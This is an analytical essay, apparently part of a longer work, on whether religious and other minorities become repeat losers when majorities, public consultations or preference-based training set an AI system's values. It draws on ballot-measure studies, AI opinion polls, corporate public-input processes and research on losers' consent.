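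Ballot measures are a closer comparison for laws on AI values because people vote on the policy itself. In *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002) examined 17 Los Angeles Times exit polls, which recorded 195,019 votes on 51 California propositions between 1978 and 2000. They estimated how likely voters of different races were to be on the winning side, holding age, income, education, region and politics constant.

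| Chance of being on the winning side | White | Black | Latino | Asian American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All propositions | 62% | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Issues that minority voters ranked as most important | 59% | 59% | 52% | 59% |
| Propositions targeting racial or ethnic minorities | 71% | 64% | 40% | 56% |

Across all propositions, race made little difference. Even a voter with the least favourable combination of characteristics was on the winning side about 54 percent of the time, against 63 percent for one with the most favourable. White voters were a large majority of the electorate, but on a typical proposition only 61 percent of them voted the same way. White and Black support differed by 13 percentage points on average, half the gap between liberals and conservatives.

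Latinos lost much more often on the few measures that targeted minorities. The researchers found eight such measures among 128 initiatives and referendums since 1970, and had data on six. One of them, Proposition 227 of 1998, dismantled bilingual education. An estimated 67 percent of white voters supported it, compared with 37 percent of Latinos. A law requiring AI tutors to teach in English would raise a similar issue. An average over all 51 propositions counts Proposition 227 the same as a routine bond measure, although Proposition 227 may matter far more to a family whose children speak Spanish.

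On the same targeted measures, self-described liberals had a 30 percent chance of winning, compared with 40 percent for Latinos. If only the number of losses mattered, liberals would have the stronger complaint, but white liberals didn't usually have children who would lose bilingual lessons.

The groups that lose most also differ between the two studies. Latinos were the least likely to be superlosers when people voted for candidates, but lost most often on the California measures that targeted minorities. The studies cover different places and periods, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a group's record in elections doesn't reliably predict how it would fare in votes on AI values.

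Group averages also don't show whether the same people keep losing. A win rate of about 60 percent could mean that everyone wins six votes in ten, or that 60 percent of people always win and 40 percent always lose, as in the invented example. Hajnal and colleagues pooled answers from different people in different years, so they couldn't tell whether some Latinos, for instance, lost almost every time. They also couldn't study gay and lesbian voters, because the polls didn't record sexual orientation, or Native Americans, because too few took part.

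In a later book, *Dangerously Divided*, Hajnal used surveys of about half a million Americans to compare what people wanted the federal government to spend with what it then spent, in 11 policy areas over four decades. Clark reports in *A Nation Dangerously Divided* that the government was 5 percent more likely to ignore Black voters' preferences than white voters'. The gap disappeared when Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress.

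Party control therefore matters for AI. People who object to the federal order on "woke AI" may see the next president revoke it. A religious minority in a state where both parties favour neutral AI tutors can't expect a similar change, because a new governor wouldn't change the law.

### Do disagreements about AI follow the same lines?

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought so. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting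 workers. Few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

AI policy therefore hasn't become a simple contest between the parties. The strict religious parents may well agree with most Americans about the pace of AI development, human control and jobs. If legislators voted on those subjects as well as on AI tutors, the parents could be on the winning side of several votes.

Those victories would give them no influence over what a tutor tells their children about God or sex. The parents' views on these subjects come from one religious doctrine, so if they lose one vote, they are more likely to lose the next. But their allies would still vary by question. Many voters outside their community oppose abortion, so the parents might win a vote on abortion advice in a conservative state. They would have far fewer allies if they asked for a tutor that teaches their particular faith as true.

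Questions about race and sex seem likely to follow party lines more closely than questions about pace, since the federal order already takes a side on them and Americans' votes divide sharply by race. This evidence is indirect, because people who vote for different parties might still agree about how a chatbot should answer a child's question.

The best-known evidence on differences between countries is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), for which Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The participants came from 233 countries and territories. Countries fell into three broad clusters, and people in the one that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had a weaker preference for saving the young over the old than people in the other two. Respondents' education, religiosity and political views made only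 small differences. The participants were volunteers who found the website, so they weren't representative of their countries, and their choices about crashes may reveal little about their views on religion or abortion. But the results show that a person could be in the majority at home and in the minority among a model's users worldwide.

Separate poll results can't show how often the same people are in the minority. In the AP-NORC poll, about 36 percent of people didn't say that AI was developing too fast, and about 20 percent didn't consider human control highly important. The two groups might not overlap at all, or the second could fall entirely inside the first, so between 0 and 20 percent of people could be in the minority on both questions. If the answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 7 percent. Pollsters can calculate the real overlap when the same people answer both questions,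 but they rarely publish it.

Even published figures on how much the minorities on different AI questions overlap would describe people's opinions at only one moment. Researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly to learn whether they stay in the minority as new questions arise. They would also have to compare people's answers with what governments do, because the majority doesn't always get its way. In an AP-NORC poll, most Americans said AI was moving too fast, but Trump resisted calls to slow it down, citing competition with China.

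Small groups are especially hard to study with ordinary polls. If a religious community made up one-twelfth of the population, a national poll of 1,000 people would include about 83 of its members. The margin of error for their views would be about 11 percentage points, even if every member were equally likely to take part. The poll might correctly show that most people favour neutral AI tutors but provide very little information about the people who lose.

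## How can one detect repeat losers in public consultations on AI norms?

In a public consultation on AI norms, or public-input process, members of the public propose or vote on norms for an AI system. Such consultations can reveal repeat losers better than separate polls can, because each participant votes on many questions and the organiser keeps the answers. AI companies have run the best-known consultations, and the results had no legal force. But a legislature or regulator could run one before passing an AI value law and find out which groups would lose yet again under it.

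### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked members of the public to help write a chatbot's constitution, the list of principles a model applies when it grades answers during training. They recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but didn't select for race because the survey company's tools didn't track it (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that confused participants submitted off-topic statements in pilots without this filter.

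Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the organisers put at 34 per person on average. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that this kind of training can't meet, such as reporting crimes.

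Polis places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters. This produced two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members before the organisers removed invalid participants. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, the share of group A that agreed multiplied by the share of group B that agreed. If 95 percent of A and 50 percent of B agree with a statement, it scores 0.475, even though 79 percent of all participants agree.

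They then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, objects that the organisers chose principles by majority vote although substantial minorities disagreed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise calls the process a kind of majority rule. The rule was stricter than a simple majority, since a statement could pass only if at least 72 percent of each group agreed with it. But it protected only the groups the software found. Suppose the strict religious community made up one-twelfth of the 1,094 people in the two groups, and all 91 of its members rejected a statement that everyone else accepted. If they were all in group B, 76 percent of that group would still agree, and the statement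 would pass with a score of 0.76. If they were all in group A, it would score 0.87.

Some statements failed because few people liked them. One was "AI should be an ordained minister", which may be the closest any participant came to asking for a tutor with religious beliefs. Another was a proposal to keep diversity, equity and inclusion out of training. Other statements failed because the two groups disagreed about them. These included one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

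The organisers had also supplied 21 sample statements, eight of which they tagged as potentially controversial. Only one of the eight, which opposed endorsing conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart among the 75 principles. No principle requires a model to respect non-Western perspectives, put marginalised communities first or support democracy. The process reached consensus largely by leaving out contested questions, so the model or its developer still had to settle them. The process did settle one question against the religious parents, because the final list includes a principle favouring answers that reflect "all sides of a situation".

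Huang and colleagues concluded that participants tended to agree. The median statement scored 0.25 on their index of polarisation, which corresponds to a seven-to-one split if nobody passes. That is a low score, but the same eighth of the participants could have been on the losing side nearly every time.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists five Anthropic employees, several Claude models and many other contributors as authors. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, complains that the document leaves the decisions to Anthropic.

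### Rankings and criteria at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and a third lived in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, the company's published specification. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

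Researchers and a reasoning model turned the largest gaps into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of them. The work focused on preferences that the crowd shared and left disagreement among participants to future research, so a group that disagreed with most of the crowd had little chance of producing a proposal. OpenAI also didn't check the final proposals with the participants. An average agreement of 80 percent doesn't show whether the same people disagreed with the Model Spec each time.

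In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released *CoVal*, a fuller record of the same participants' views. Besides ranking answers, participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The full dataset contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants.

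In one request, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four surviving criteria requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many strict religious parents would disagree, but someone who saw only the short version couldn't tell how many participants objected.

Hitzig and colleagues then had 982 people rank new answers. Scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of answer pairs, but matched individuals' choices only a little over 60 percent of the time. A method can thus predict a crowd's ranking fairly well and still mispredict many of its members' choices. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which OpenAI is still investing.

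### Auditing the votes

An auditor with each participant's voting record could check who keeps losing. Suppose a state education department asks 120 people to vote on ten statements about AI tutors and adopts every statement that most of them support. Each statement passes by 90 votes to 30. Ten participants belong to a strict religious community and vote against every statement. The other 20 votes against come from a different mix of people for each statement.

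The auditor starts by recording how each participant voted on each statement and whether the department adopted or rejected it. A participant wins on a statement if she agreed with it and the department adopted it, or if she disagreed and the department rejected it. Her win rate is her wins divided by the votes she cast, leaving out passes and statements she never saw.

| | Religious participants (10) | Everyone else (110) |
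| --- | --- | --- |
| Average votes lost, out of ten | 10 | 1.8 |
| Win rate | 0% | 82% |
| Average votes lost if dissent were random | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The overall win rate of 75 percent hides the pattern. Some people will always lose more often than others by luck, so the auditor needs to know how much variation luck would produce. She shuffles the votes within each statement, using a computer to deal the 90 votes for and 30 against at random among the 120 participants, then doing the same for the other nine statements. This keeps every majority the same size but breaks any tendency for the same people to dissent together. She repeats the procedure several thousand times. Only about one shuffle in 20 would include anyone who lost eight or more votes, whereas ten people in the real records lost all ten.

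Next, the auditor clusters participants by their votes, as Polis does, which can reveal a minority that nobody thought to ask about, such as people who think AI systems might have feelings. She also groups participants by the religion, language, race or disability they declared, which can reveal a group that loses often without voting as a bloc. In about 95 percent of shuffles, the ten religious participants would lose between 1.7 and 3.3 votes each on average, so an average of four would already stand out.

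Software that clusters people by their votes can produce false alarms, because it will find groups with different win rates even in random data. The auditor can avoid this by using half of the statements to find the clusters and comparing their win rates on the other half. If she instead groups people by declared identity and checks 20 groups, about one will fall outside the 95 percent range by luck, so she should choose the groups in advance or apply a stricter standard.

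Near-duplicate statements can also inflate a person's count of losses. Participants in the 2023 consultation submitted ten similar statements about objectivity and bias, which Huang and colleagues merged into four. A person who wanted a believing tutor might have lost ten times on what was effectively one question. An auditor should merge such statements or shuffle them together as a block. She should also ask people how much each question matters to them, as OpenAI's survey did with its ratings.

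The model may also not follow the adopted principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether their model followed its public constitution. On opinion surveys, a model trained on Anthropic's own principles gave answers slightly closer to those of every US political group than the public model did, probably because the public model declined to answer more often. An auditor should therefore calculate win rates again, comparing people's votes with the finished model's answers.

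A single consultation can't show whether the same people keep losing, however many statements it includes. The auditor has to invite the same people back, ask them new questions and see how the first round's biggest losers do in the second. If they were just unlucky, they should now win about as often as everyone else. Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of their original participants, so this is practical. But those people ranked new answers to requests they had already seen, so the study didn't test whether they would also lose on new subjects.

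People who lost badly in one round may not return for the next. If the ten religious participants quit after the first round and the others vote as before, the average win rate rises from 75 to 82 percent and the audit finds no repeat losers. The auditor should therefore publish the first-round win rates of the people who left.

Even a careful audit shows only who loses, not whether the losses are unfair. For example, people who wanted chatbots to humiliate disabled children would have a very low win rate, and nobody should change the rules to raise it.

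### Ten people in a sample of 1,000

In the invented consultation, the ten religious participants were easy to find because they always voted together and lost. Most small groups are less uniform. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. If five of those ten supported a statement, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 31 percentage points. Support in the whole group could then plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent.

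Polis makes repeat losers harder to detect because nobody votes on every statement. The average participant in 2023 voted on 34 statements, about an eighth of the 275 that passed moderation. If the software had assigned those statements at random, a typical statement would have received only one vote from a group of ten. Any two members would have voted on about four of the same statements, too few to give much evidence that they vote alike.

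Pooling votes across statements makes it easier to detect a small group that keeps losing. Ten people who cast 34 votes each supply 340 votes, enough to notice if they lose almost all of them. But the ten would also have to be typical of their group. If a religious community mostly avoids chatbots, the members who take part might be its least strict.

An organiser can instead recruit extra members of small groups. With 100 members of a group, the margin of error on a single question falls to about 10 points. Finding that many by random sampling alone would take about 10,000 participants. The organiser can count each member as a tenth of a vote in the overall result, so the group gains no extra influence.

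### Does the final list represent everyone?

An auditor can also examine the list of adopted principles as if it were an elected committee. In 2015 the computer scientist Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed a test for committees called justified representation. Suppose n voters each approve as many candidates as they like, and the committee has k seats. Any group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate is large enough to deserve a seat. The committee passes if every such group includes at least one voter who approves of a winner.

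Suppose 100 people are choosing five principles, so a group needs 20 members to qualify for representation. Eighty people approve statements A to E, which all favour neutral tutors. The other 20 approve only F, which would allow believing tutors. Choosing the five most popular statements gives A to E. This list fails the test because the 20 agree on F but approve nothing on the list. Replacing E with F would fix it.

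If the consultation adds a statement that the AI shouldn't lie, which all 100 people approve, the five most popular statements are this one and four of the statements on neutrality. The list passes the test because the 20 religious participants approve of the honesty statement, but they have still lost every question that divided them from the majority.

Passing the test therefore shows very little when a list contains uncontroversial principles, as the public constitution of 2023 does. With 1,002 participants and 75 principles, any 14 people who shared a favourite statement would have been entitled to representation, but a principle against lying would have satisfied nearly every such group. Stronger versions of the test entitle larger groups to more principles. A group with one-twelfth of the participants would be entitled to six, but six principles about honesty, courtesy and safety would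 satisfy that requirement. The test becomes more informative if the auditor first removes the statements that almost everyone supports, just as some rules that give past losers more weight ignore uncontroversial decisions.

Unlike group-aware consensus, justified representation covers every sufficiently large group with a shared preference, whether or not software or a questionnaire has identified it. But it counts only approvals. If the religious parents approve of the principle on honesty, a list with that principle can pass even if it also includes ten principles that they consider harmful to their children. Group-aware consensus addresses this problem, at least for groups as large as the clusters in Polis, so an auditor has reason to use both.

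### Losing in training, without a vote

When developers train a model on people's ratings, a minority can lose even without a vote. A common method turns raters' comparisons of answers into scores, and the gap between two scores reflects the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Developers then train the model to give high-scoring answers, while a penalty limits how far it can move from its earlier behaviour.

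The size of the penalty affects how completely the majority wins. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a neutral answer about God or a believing one. In the standard mathematical version of the method, fully trained models would give the believing answer this often:

| Raters who prefer the believing answer | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 40% | 1.7% |
| One in twelve | 8.3% | About 1 time in 26 billion |

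With a penalty of 1, the model reproduces the division among the raters. With a penalty of 0.1, training raises the odds to the tenth power. Odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, become about 58 to 1, and odds of 11 to 1 become about 26 billion to 1. Real training never follows the formula exactly, but developers often use small penalties and choose them for technical reasons, so 60 percent support can produce 98 percent of the answers without anyone deciding that it should.

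A larger penalty wouldn't give the religious parents what they want either, because a tutor that spoke as a believer at random would usually do so with the wrong children. The parents would need a model that adapted to each family.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60 raters value a neutral answer at 10 and a believing one at 9, while 40 value the believing answer at 10 and the neutral one at 0. The neutral answer wins 60 to 40, but its total value to the raters is 600, against 940 for the believing answer, a ratio of about 1.6. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call the worst possible ratio of this kind a method's distortion. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because their comparisons wouldn't show how much they care either.

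Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that builders of training datasets also filter out examples on which raters disagree, treating the disagreement as noise. This removes the cases in which someone might notice a minority. They tested four models on 91 difficult prompts and judged that only 13.7 percent of the answers recognised the difficulty and handled it properly. The prompts included ambiguous requests and conflicts between goals as well as disagreements between groups, so the figure doesn't measure how minorities in particular fare.

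Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to this kind of training. When there are three or more possible answers, no rule for combining ratings can always respect unanimous preferences, produce a consistent ranking, compare two answers without regard to a third, and avoid making one rater a dictator. Mishra therefore wanted developers to disclose which rule they use, and noted that OpenAI's documentation didn't. By Mishra's account, about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, probably because their labour was cheap. An auditor would need to know both the rule and who the raters were to calculate anyone's win rate.

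Training a system to please a majority doesn't always hurt the minority. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes a system trained to win votes in a game where four players, usually one richer than the rest, invested in a common fund. The system decided how to divide the returns. Its scheme won 66 percent of the votes against equal shares and smaller majorities against two other schemes. The researchers also trained a rival system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal funds, that system paid mostly the three poorer ones. The richer player soon stopped investing, which left everyone worse off, and 57 percent of participants preferred the first system's scheme.

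The richer player was outnumbered three to one, but the others needed her money. Religious families lack this leverage over the majority, because everyone else loses little if those families stop using a public AI tutor.

### What a summary leaves out

Organisers increasingly use language models to summarise participants' comments, since few officials have time to read thousands of them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour using AI to help large groups deliberate, but they acknowledge that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented in models' training data and in the summaries models write. They cite earlier research for this, and they had little reason to exaggerate a point that counts against their own proposal.

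*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) offers a way to check whether AI summaries of public opinion represent minority views less well. Its researchers collected opinions on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each participant whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Several models then summarised 1,000 opinions at a time, and the researchers compared how well the summaries represented participants who had said yes and everyone else. Because people can be wrong about what most Americans think, the researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions. An education department could do the same with comments on AI tutors, and could ask religious participants whether they recognise their view in the summary.

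Short summaries lose rare ideas even when the model writing them is unbiased. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents deliberated and drafted 1,000 policies for governing large groups of AI agents. Of these, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action, but only 35 protected an agent from punishment for reporting a problem. A summary of the most common rules would probably omit that protection, regardless of its merit. If agents like these voted on behalf of people, an auditor would also have to check that each agent held its person's views, because inaccurate agents could leave a minority's views out before the first vote.

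### Missing votes, missing people and privacy

Missing votes can make a win rate nearly meaningless. Suppose someone in the 2023 consultation won about three-quarters of her 34 votes. Her win rate across all 275 statements could be anywhere from 9 to 97 percent, depending on how she would have voted on the other 241. The gaps may also be systematic, because the software chooses which statements to show and people may pass on subjects they find embarrassing. Organisers could reduce the problem by having everyone vote on the same 20 or so contested statements before the rest.

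An audit also misses people who never took part. OpenAI's survey excluded anyone who couldn't read English, and the 2023 consultation excluded people who hadn't been following AI, a group that may include much of a strict religious community. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking who was excluded and not averaging answers where there is no consensus. To check who was excluded, an auditor could compare the participants with census figures or a community's own membership records, but neither would show whether the members who volunteered think like those who stayed away.

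Privacy limits how much an organiser can publish. In interviews for *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants in an experiment on group decisions said they wanted to see who had voted and how. Publishing that could endanger a teenager in the religious community who had voted to let chatbots discuss homosexuality. Removing names may not protect her. Ten yes-or-no votes can form 1,024 patterns, about as many as each of these consultations had participants, so a neighbour who knew a few of her opinions might be able to pick out her record.

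The organiser could give the individual records to an independent auditor and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. With a minimum of 50 people, nobody could trace a result to the teenager. But a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have only ten members in a sample of 1,000, and its losses would never appear in the published results.

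## Do losers accept AI laws if they might win later?

An audit can show that the same people keep losing on AI, but not how they will respond. Losers' consent is the willingness of those who lose a vote to accept the result and the system that produced it. Some writers claim that people accept defeat when they expect another chance to win, a claim about behaviour that researchers can test. Others make the moral claim that defeat is fair only if the losers have a real chance of becoming the majority. Either claim could be true without the other, since a group might obey an unfair law because it is too weak to resist, or defy a fair one out of anger.

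### Why would a losing party wait?

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (1999) imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin, possibly a biased one. The winners take the larger share of what a government can hand out, and toss again when their term ends. The losers could fight for power, but they will wait if they expect to gain more from future tosses, even if they think the result is unjust.

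Suppose the side in power gets 70 percent of the benefits each term and the other side gets 30 percent, and that people value each term 80 percent as much as the one before it. The losers have the same chance, q, of winning power in each later term. If all the benefits from one term count as 1, waiting gives the losers 0.3 now and 4 × (0.3 + 0.4q) later, or 1.5 + 1.6q in total. If fighting would be worth 1.8 to them, they wait as long as q is above about 19 percent.

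A small group with no chance of winning gets only 1.5 from waiting, but it will still obey if fighting would be worth 1.0. The winners could cut its share from 30 percent to 20 percent before it had any reason to fight. So a small group's obedience is poor evidence that it has a chance of winning, let alone that the majority treats it fairly.

Przeworski describes an election as a way of "flexing muscles", because each side learns from it who would probably win a fight. He is not persuaded that voting creates a duty to obey, and knows of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people comply. His evidence is about whole countries. Democracies were more likely to collapse when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years, though national income mattered far more than either. These findings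 concern groups strong enough to bring down a government, so they don't cover the strict religious community, which has one voter in twelve.

### A minority that may become the majority

The moral claim owes much to the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen. *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision* distinguishes two arguments he gave for majority rule. One is that it maximises liberty, which Kelsen defined as agreement between a person's will and the rules in force. If 100 people can change a rule by simple majority, at most 50 have to live under a rule they want to change. If change requires unanimity, one person can keep the other 99 under a rule they all reject. This argument depends only on how many people live under rules they oppose, so it gives a persistent minority no special complaint, even if the same people lose every time.

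Kelsen's other argument starts from relativism. He held that nobody can show a political value to be absolutely correct, so the minority may be right. In *Absolutism and Relativism in Philosophy and Politics* (1948), he concluded that the minority "must have full opportunity of becoming the majority". The religious parents would reject his premise, since they believe scripture is absolutely true. But they could accept the weaker premise that voters make mistakes and need a way to correct them.

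"Full opportunity" could mean a decent probability of winning or just an open route to it. An open route is more plausible, because a probability requirement would make the state improve the odds of every unpopular view, including those that people have good reasons to reject. A group can win by an open route without growing. In 2015, 62 percent of Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in a referendum. Gay and lesbian people were and still are a small minority in Ireland, but they and their allies had persuaded most other voters.

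On this reading, permanent defeat doesn't by itself violate Kelsen's condition. If the parents argued for believing AI tutors for thirty years and convinced nobody, they would still have had their opportunity. The condition is therefore weaker than Christiano's demand that every significant group have some minimum of input. But it rules out a law that takes away the losers' opportunity, for example by making it harder for them to persuade anyone.

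### How much less satisfied are losers?

The standard work on the behavioural claim is *Losers' Consent*, a 2005 book by Christopher Anderson, André Blais and three other political scientists. They used the European Values Study of 1999–2000 to compare 18 older democracies with 15 post-Communist countries. According to a summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, voters for losing parties supported the political system less than voters for winning parties on every measure, including belief in core democratic principles. Losing had a stronger effect in the newer democracies.

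In one of the book's analyses, covering 11,815 people in the 15 countries then in the European Union, backing a losing party modestly lowered satisfaction with democracy, by 0.14 on a four-point scale. Farrer and Zingher (2018) repeated the analysis on a larger European sample in *A global analysis of how losing an election affects voter satisfaction* and found a drop of 0.16.

The book also found that losers were less dissatisfied under proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. Farrer and Zingher tested this on other continents. Their estimates of the gap between winners and losers, on the same four-point scale, were:

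| Region | Majoritarian system | Proportional system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Asia | 0.18 (mixed systems) | No clear gap |
| Latin America | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Africa | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Proportional rules were associated with a smaller satisfaction gap between winners and losers in Europe and Asia but a larger one in Latin America and Africa. When Farrer and Zingher pooled all four regions, proportional rules were linked to more satisfied losers only in countries that had been stable democracies for roughly 40 years. They suggest that voters elsewhere can't predict which parties will last or enter a coalition, so they can expect little from a few seats in opposition. Comparisons between countries also can't show what would happen if one country changed its rules. The evidence gives some support for using proportional representation to reconcile outvoted groups to AI value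 laws in Western Europe, but very little for using it elsewhere.

The gap has grown since the book appeared. Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, combined 1.2 million survey responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference in satisfaction between winners and losers rose from 5.5 points to 10.3, mostly because losers became less satisfied. Dawson attributes about 27 percent of the growth to weakening democratic institutions, such as free elections and freedom of expression. When these weaken, the consequences of losing are worse. The trend varied widely between countries. In the United States, winners and losers both became less satisfied and the gap shrank slightly.

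Polarisation is harder to assess. *Losing the vote, losing the faith*, published in *The Loop*, draws on panel surveys from the British elections of 2015 and 2019 and argues that deeply polarised voters find defeat painful to accept. But Dawson found no clear sign that rising polarisation explained the growing gap. Most of Dawson's surveys weren't timed to follow an election, so they may understate any burst of anger that polarised losers feel just after the result.

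### Unhappy losers who still accept the rules

A dissatisfied loser may still accept the result. In *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?*, Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier researchers for treating dissatisfaction as a lack of consent. They compared winners' and losers' answers in surveys from 35 elections in 30 countries on whether the majority's will should prevail over minority rights, and whether a strong leader may bend the rules. Winners agreed more with each, but by only about 0.06 points on a five-point scale once the researchers allowed for the size of each person's party. The gap in satisfaction with democracy was about three times as large.

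They also studied a natural experiment in New Zealand. After the 2017 election, the governing National Party had the most seats, and most people expected it to stay in power. On 19 October, a smaller party unexpectedly chose to govern with Labour instead. Interviewers for an election survey questioned 1,019 people before the announcement and 789 after it. National voters interviewed afterwards were 0.3 points less satisfied with democracy, on a five-point scale, than those interviewed before. Their support for minority rights and legal limits on leaders hardly differed. Labour voters, however, became somewhat more willing to accept a strong leader who bends the rules.

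That last result should worry minorities, who depend on the winners' restraint. Answers to general questions about minority rights may also be poor evidence of what winners would do in a particular case. A voter who strongly supports minority rights might not think that a ban on AI tutors that are believers threatens those rights.

Losers may support the rules because they expect to be protected by them until they win. On this view, according to a ScienceBlog account of research by Ferrer and others, elections are like an insurance policy that citizens support out of self-interest, "knowing the wheel turns". If that is the reason, the finding offers little reassurance about people who never win. Parties could keep accepting defeat while a persistent minority in the same country lost its reason to do so.

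Cruz and Dausgaard followed 8,141 Latin American legislators and found that they, too, trusted elections less and were less satisfied with democracy when their party lost influence over the government or legislature. Przeworski's theory is mainly about politicians, because they decide whether a party goes on competing, but a tiny minority may have no legislators.

### Does each further defeat make things worse?

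Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, directly tested the effect of repeated defeat. They asked 2,146 people in Ireland to vote in three mock referendums, on shortening the wait for a divorce, lowering the voting age and removing from the constitution a passage about women's life in the home. After each vote, the researchers told participants whether most others had agreed with them. These results were invented and assigned at random.

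Even one loss mattered. People who lost the first vote were less willing to accept the decision than people who won it, by 1.79 points on a seven-point scale. Further losses then added to the damage. Average ratings of the fairness of the process fell from 5.82 out of 7 among people who never lost to 5.62 after one loss, 5.31 after two and 5.09 after three. (Anyone who suspected a fix was right.)

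Attitudes to the political system changed much less. Only people who lost all three votes differed clearly from those who won all three, by 0.26 points on an 11-point scale of satisfaction with democracy and 0.7 on a 41-point scale of political trust. Even the three-time losers' satisfaction with democracy rose slightly during the survey, though less than the winners' did. They were also the only group that never won, so one win in three may be enough to keep people's faith in the system.

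Evidence from real elections is mixed. Curini, Jou and Memoli (2012) studied 31 countries and called the effect of past wins and losses on satisfaction with democracy "marginal". The University of Gothenburg's *Repeated electoral defeats have negative effects on political trust* describes a study that followed the same Dutch voters over several years. People whose party lost twice in a row came to trust politicians and parliament less than people whose party lost and then won, but their satisfaction with democracy did not fall. Nor did they consistently trust institutions less than people whose party won and then lost, so the latest result seems to have mattered more than earlier ones.

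These studies show that losing hurts and a recent win helps. They don't establish that a long run of defeats has an effect of its own, and none of them followed a persistent minority. Two lost elections, or three mock votes within one survey, are very different from a lifetime of defeat on the subjects a community cares about most. Kern and colleagues state that they weren't trying to capture the effects of systematic exclusion from power. People who have always lost may be angrier than these participants, or they may have stopped expecting anything from politics and so feel each new defeat less.

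### Waiting for the next president

Supporters of a large party can expect their party to set AI policy at some point. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI that, among other things, directed agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed another order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He signed the order on "woke AI" in July.

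A Democrat who dislikes these orders has good reason to wait. If each party has an even chance of winning every presidential election, the Democrats have a one in eight chance of losing three in a row. Because both presidents acted by executive order, the next president can undo the policy within days. New York's law on chatbots and minors would be harder to reverse, since repeal would need both houses of the legislature and normally the governor's signature.

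Suppose that 2 percent of Americans want public AI tutors to teach their faith as true. The reversal of 2025 replaced one large coalition's values with another's, and neither coalition offered such tutors. The 2 percent could benefit from Guinier's shifting majorities in a close election, but neither party will court them if they always vote the same way, or if promising such tutors would lose the party more votes than it gained.

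So the group can't expect to govern and has little to bargain with. Its best hope is to persuade other people, as Irish campaigners for same-sex marriage did.

A later victory can also come too late, because a new government can't redo a child's upbringing the way it can refund an unjust tax. If a neutral tutor taught a girl from age six to sixteen, repealing the law when she is seventeen would help only younger children.

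### When the law changes how people are persuaded

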